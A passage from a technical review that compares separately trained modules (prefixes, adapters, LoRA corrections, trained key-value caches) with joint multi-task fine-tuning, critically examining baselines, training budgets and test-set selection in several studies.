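A user of joined prefixes can remove a source task by leaving out its prefix. Huang and colleagues tried every way of removing up to two of the seven prefixes and reported the best result for each target. The average rose from 83.85 to 84.48 with at most one removal and to 84.97 with at most two. Removing SST-2 helped inference and common sense, and removing ReCoRD helped sentiment analysis.

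These are the best of 8 and 29 combinations respectively, and the researchers don't mention choosing them on separate data. If removal made no real difference and scores varied independently by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of 8 would lie about 0.7 points above the mean, and the best of 29 about 1.0. The reported gains are 0.6 and 1.1, so chance could account for most of them. The search is still convenient, because the joint method would need 28 more training runs to try the same combinations.

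In another experiment, the researchers added the source tasks one at a time, in eight different orders, with a fixed number of training steps per round. The prefix method used all of a round's steps to train the new task's prefix. The joint method retrained the whole model on every task so far, so by the seventh round each task got about a seventh of the steps. Prefixes did better in every round, and when the researchers reduced the number of steps, the performance of joint training fell far more.

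This is good evidence that prefixes need less training to update. It is weaker evidence that they transfer better, because the final set of prefixes has had seven rounds of training, while the final joint model had to relearn all seven tasks in one round. The first round is the most informative about transfer, because each method has then trained on only one source task. If prefixes lead at that point, interference between tasks can't explain it, but keeping the pretrained weights intact might.

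### What else differed

Separate training was only one of several differences between the two methods in the main experiment:

| | Joined prefixes | Joint fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Source tasks per training run | 1 | 7 |
| What training changes | 1.7 million prefix numbers | all 355 million weights |
| Examples processed in training | about 64 million | 6.4 million |
| Learning rate | 0.005 | 0.00001 |
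| Extra positions when reading a text | 35 | none |

The most serious problem with the comparison may be the unequal amount of training. The source datasets have 1.609 million examples in total, and each prefix trained for 40 passes over its own dataset, so together the prefixes processed about 64 million examples. The joint model trained for 400,000 steps with 16 examples each, or 6.4 million examples, about a tenth as many. A prefix may need more steps than full fine-tuning, so equal numbers would not necessarily be fair, but the paper doesn't show that the joint model had stopped improving.

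Huang and colleagues write that they sampled "uniformly" from the source tasks, which also leaves unclear how the baseline balanced them. If every task had an equal share, the model went through WinoGrande about 23 times and Yelp-2 fewer than twice. If every example was equally likely, WinoGrande supplied only 2.5% of the training data, as in the earlier sampling example, which has the same seven dataset sizes. Either way, the joint model was trained on fewer WinoGrande examples than the WinoGrande prefix was. WinoGrande is the only commonsense source, so this difference could explain much of the lead on CosmosQA even if the tasks did not conflict.

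Huang and colleagues say one advantage of separate training is that each task can have its own learning rate. But they list a single rate for all seven prefixes, so this advantage probably didn't contribute to the result.

Two further models would separate the effect of separate training from the effect of using a prefix on frozen weights. The first is a 35-position prefix trained jointly on all seven tasks, with the model's weights still frozen. The second uses seven separately trained LoRA corrections, which change the weights. Earlier soft-prompt results offer a rough substitute for the first. On SuperGLUE, the jointly trained prompt of multitask prompt tuning did better than ATTEMPT, which mixes separately trained prompts. The two methods differ in other ways and the scores on one of the datasets are doubtful, but the comparison gives no reason to think that prompts need separate training.

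### Single-task experts without prefixes

If separate training is what helps, it should also help with other kinds of module. In *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained a separate adapter of about 100 million weights for each of 296 written templates, on a frozen T5 with 3 billion weights. They call the model with one adapter an expert. The templates come from 36 datasets, nearly the same as those used for T0. They compared the experts with T0-3B, which learned its tasks jointly. None of the models was trained on the target tasks.

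| Model | 11 unseen classification datasets | 8 unseen writing tasks |
|---|---|---|
| T0-3B | 51.43 | 37.98 |
| Expert retrieved for each task | 53.48 | 32.61 |
| Best single expert, chosen by test score | 54.63 | 44.81 |
| Best expert for each task, chosen by test score | 63.37 | 51.67 |

The paper's main result is that an expert trained on one template can beat a model trained on hundreds of templates. But only 7 of the 296 experts did so on the classification datasets, and the researchers picked the best one by its score on those same datasets. The expert trained on CosmosQA did best on classification. The one trained on dialogue summaries did best on writing, but scored 9 points below T0-3B on classification. A jointly trained model is therefore safer when nobody knows which expert to pick.

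Retrieval is the only method in the table that a user could reproduce without labelled target examples, and its results are mixed. Using RoSPr's retrieval procedure, Jang and colleagues gained 2.1 points on classification and lost 5.4 on writing. Their classification score is almost the same as that of RoSPr, which added a soft prompt to T0. On the classification datasets, separately trained adapters can therefore replace multi-task fine-tuning, although they are hundreds of times larger than a soft prompt.

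On the 36 training datasets, the experts averaged 57.7, compared with 47.3 for T0-3B. Retrieval found an expert from the right dataset for 280 of the 296 templates. Jang and colleagues attribute T0-3B's lower score to interference in joint training. Capacity could also matter, since the adapters have almost 30 billion weights in total, but the larger T0-11B scored only 50.0. Different amounts of training per task are another possible cause.

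Adding experts for eight new tasks to the library left scores on the old training tasks unchanged and lowered the average on the unseen classification datasets by only 0.15 points. The jointly trained model did nearly as well. When it continued training on the eight tasks along with examples from the old ones, it gained 0.2 points on the old tasks and lost 0.6 on the unseen datasets. It scored 54.5 on the new tasks, compared with 55.6 for the experts.

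Merging the experts was less successful. Averaging the two adapters that did best on classification gave 51.99, lower than either one alone.

*Learning to Route Among Specialized Experts for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2024) trains a LoRA correction for each of T0's 36 datasets. It then freezes each correction and spends another 100 steps training its gate, a vector used to identify the token vectors that the correction is useful for. At test time, every layer applies to each token the two corrections whose gates match it best, rather than averaging the corrections or choosing a single one.

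With this routing, the separate corrections averaged 56.9 on T0's held-out datasets, compared with 51.6 for T0-3B. On two collections of BIG-bench tasks, they tied T0-3B at 34.9 on the first and scored 37.3 against its 36.6 on the second. Only one of the three benchmarks therefore showed a large gain. On T0's held-out datasets, averaging all the corrections gave 45.4. Retrieving one correction per input gave 50.0, slightly below T0-3B, whereas Jang and colleagues found retrieval slightly above it. Increasing the pool from 36 to 166 corrections raised one BIG-bench score by 0.7 points and lowered the other by 2.1.

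Both studies used the public T0-3B as the joint model instead of training their own. Its developers had chosen its data mixture, learning rate and training time, so a difference of a few points could come from those choices rather than from separate training.

### The same LoRA, trained separately or jointly

Ostapenko, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Modular LLMs by Building and Reusing a Library of LoRAs*, trained both versions themselves, one with a single LoRA correction for all 256 tasks and the other with a separate correction for each. Each task had up to 10,000 examples. The corrections had rank 4 and acted on the attention layers of two frozen models, Phi-2 (2.8 billion weights) and Mistral 7B. The table gives average accuracy on ten held-out benchmarks of common sense, question answering, reasoning and programming.

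| Training | Use at test time | Phi-2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | original model | 63.8 | 59.5 |
| All tasks jointly, full fine-tuning | one model | 65.6 | not reported |
| All tasks jointly, LoRA | one correction | 65.5 | 63.1 |
| Each task separately, LoRA | average of 256 | 64.8 | 61.9 |
| Each task separately, LoRA | routed | 66.6 | 64.4 |
| Ten groups of similar tasks, LoRA | average of 10 | 67.1 | 64.6 |
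| Ten groups of similar tasks, LoRA | routed | 67.4 | 63.9 |

(For the joint Mistral model, the paper lists 50.4 on PIQA, a test of everyday physics. The printed average requires about 82, so 50.4 is probably a misprint.)

The routing needs no training. For each correction, it computes the input direction that the correction amplifies most, then sends each token to the corrections whose directions best match its vector. With routing, separate training beat joint training by 1.1 points on Phi-2 and 1.3 on Mistral, close to the lead that Huang and colleagues found for prefixes. With plain averaging, separate training trailed by 0.7 and 1.2 points. How the modules are combined therefore matters as much as how they are trained. The routed library also has 256 times as many parameters as the joint correction.

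The grouped version doesn't have this size advantage. Ostapenko and colleagues used 40% of the training steps to train separate corrections, grouped the tasks whose corrections were most similar, and used the remaining steps to train one new correction per group. The average of the ten group corrections is no larger than the joint correction, and it still did better on both models.

In a control experiment on Phi-2, ten corrections were each trained on a random tenth of the pooled examples, which mixed all the tasks, and their average scored 64.8. When each was instead trained on a random group of whole tasks, the average scored 66.4. Both versions average ten corrections, so the difference comes from dividing the examples by task. Grouping similar tasks together added another 0.3 points at the same training length.

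Training every task separately is not the best choice either. Ostapenko and colleagues trained pairs of tasks both jointly and separately, and found that joint training helped more when the corrections learned separately for the two tasks were similar. This agrees with the results on task selection, where the effect of a source task depended on the target.

Keeping tasks apart made a larger difference when the researchers continued training on new tasks. They compared several starting points for Phi-2 on 12 held-out tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, using a tenth of the training data. A new LoRA correction scored 53.9 on ROUGE-L, and one that started from the joint correction scored 56.4. Starting from the average of the separate corrections gave 62.5, and starting from the average of the ten groups' corrections gave 67.0. With all the training data, the four scores were between 75.5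 and 78.8.

### Joining separately trained document caches

The LoRA experiments support separate training, but they don't explain why seven separately trained prefixes worked together. In SkillSmith, joining two task prefixes brought almost no gain, and performance fell to near chance when 20 cartridges of patient records were combined.

Huang and colleagues' prefixes had two advantages. The first is that they were very short. With a text of 100 tokens and equal attention scores, joining the prefixes reduces each one's share of attention only from 4.8% to 3.7%, and the text still receives 74%. The second, more important advantage is that Huang and colleagues trained the classifiers after joining the prefixes, so the classifiers could learn to ignore any disturbance this caused. In the other two cases, the frozen model had to produce the answer itself.

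*Cartridges* (2025) trained key-value prefixes, called cartridges, that store documents instead of tasks. It trained one for each of four companies' annual reports and joined them in pairs without further training. On questions that needed both reports, the model gave the correct answers higher probability with a joined pair than with one cartridge or with as much of the reports' text as fitted into its context.

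*What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* tested larger numbers of cartridges on Llama-3.1-8B, using patient records. Accuracy was 60% when the model had only the right cartridge. Loading two cartridges lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, a difference that chance could explain, while four lowered it by 16.9 points and eight by 26.3. About half of the loss at eight came from duplicate copies of the marker that opens a text. This marker normally occurs only once and attracts a lot of attention, but each cartridge begins with its own copy. Deleting the duplicates reduced the loss to 12.5 points. Since the loss grows with the number of cartridges, the success with pairs and the collapse with twenty are compatible.

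The same study tried to prepare cartridges for joining by taking 30% of each one's training conversations from other patients' records, but this barely helped. The loss with eight cartridges joined was still 22.5 points. *Cartridges at Scale* had much more success by including other cartridges in the cache during a quarter of the training examples. The two studies also used different models, cartridge sizes and numbers of cartridges, so the training method may not fully explain the difference in results.

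*Where Should a Document Live* (Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues, 2026) compares trained caches, called cartridges, with LoRA corrections on Qwen3-8B. For each question, a search retrieved up to ten passages, and the model received the cartridges or corrections for the documents they came from. On technical support questions, cartridges trained in each other's presence scored 70.7 with one retrieved passage and 70.9 with ten. Averaged LoRA corrections fell from 57.4 with one passage to 23.5 with three. A single LoRA correction trained jointly on all the documents scored 40.0, which is above the three-passage score for averaged corrections but far below the cartridges' scores.

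The cache format alone does not explain this success. Rakotonirina and colleagues also tested compaction, which compresses each document's cache without training it alongside others, and its score fell from 65.4 to 26.4 as the number of passages rose from one to ten. The LoRA corrections were not trained to be combined either, so the comparison doesn't establish that caches are inherently easier to combine than weight changes. It also covers only stored knowledge, whereas Ostapenko and colleagues averaged 256 corrections for different tasks and still improved on the original model.

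Findings conflict on whether LoRA or trained caches do less damage to a model's general abilities. In *Cartridges*, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 54.7 to 45.3 as the LoRA corrections grew, but only to 54.3 as the caches grew. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that LoRA preserved general abilities at every size, whereas trained caches lowered them by 6% on average, mostly in programming.

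*Cartridges at Scale* comes closest to making the comparison missing from the prefix experiment, because it uses the same frozen model and kind of cache for both forms of training. One cache of 28,672 positions, trained on all 20 patient records together, reached 72.6% accuracy. Twenty caches with about 11,700 positions in total reached 77.8% when all were loaded, but only after they had been trained while loaded alongside one another.
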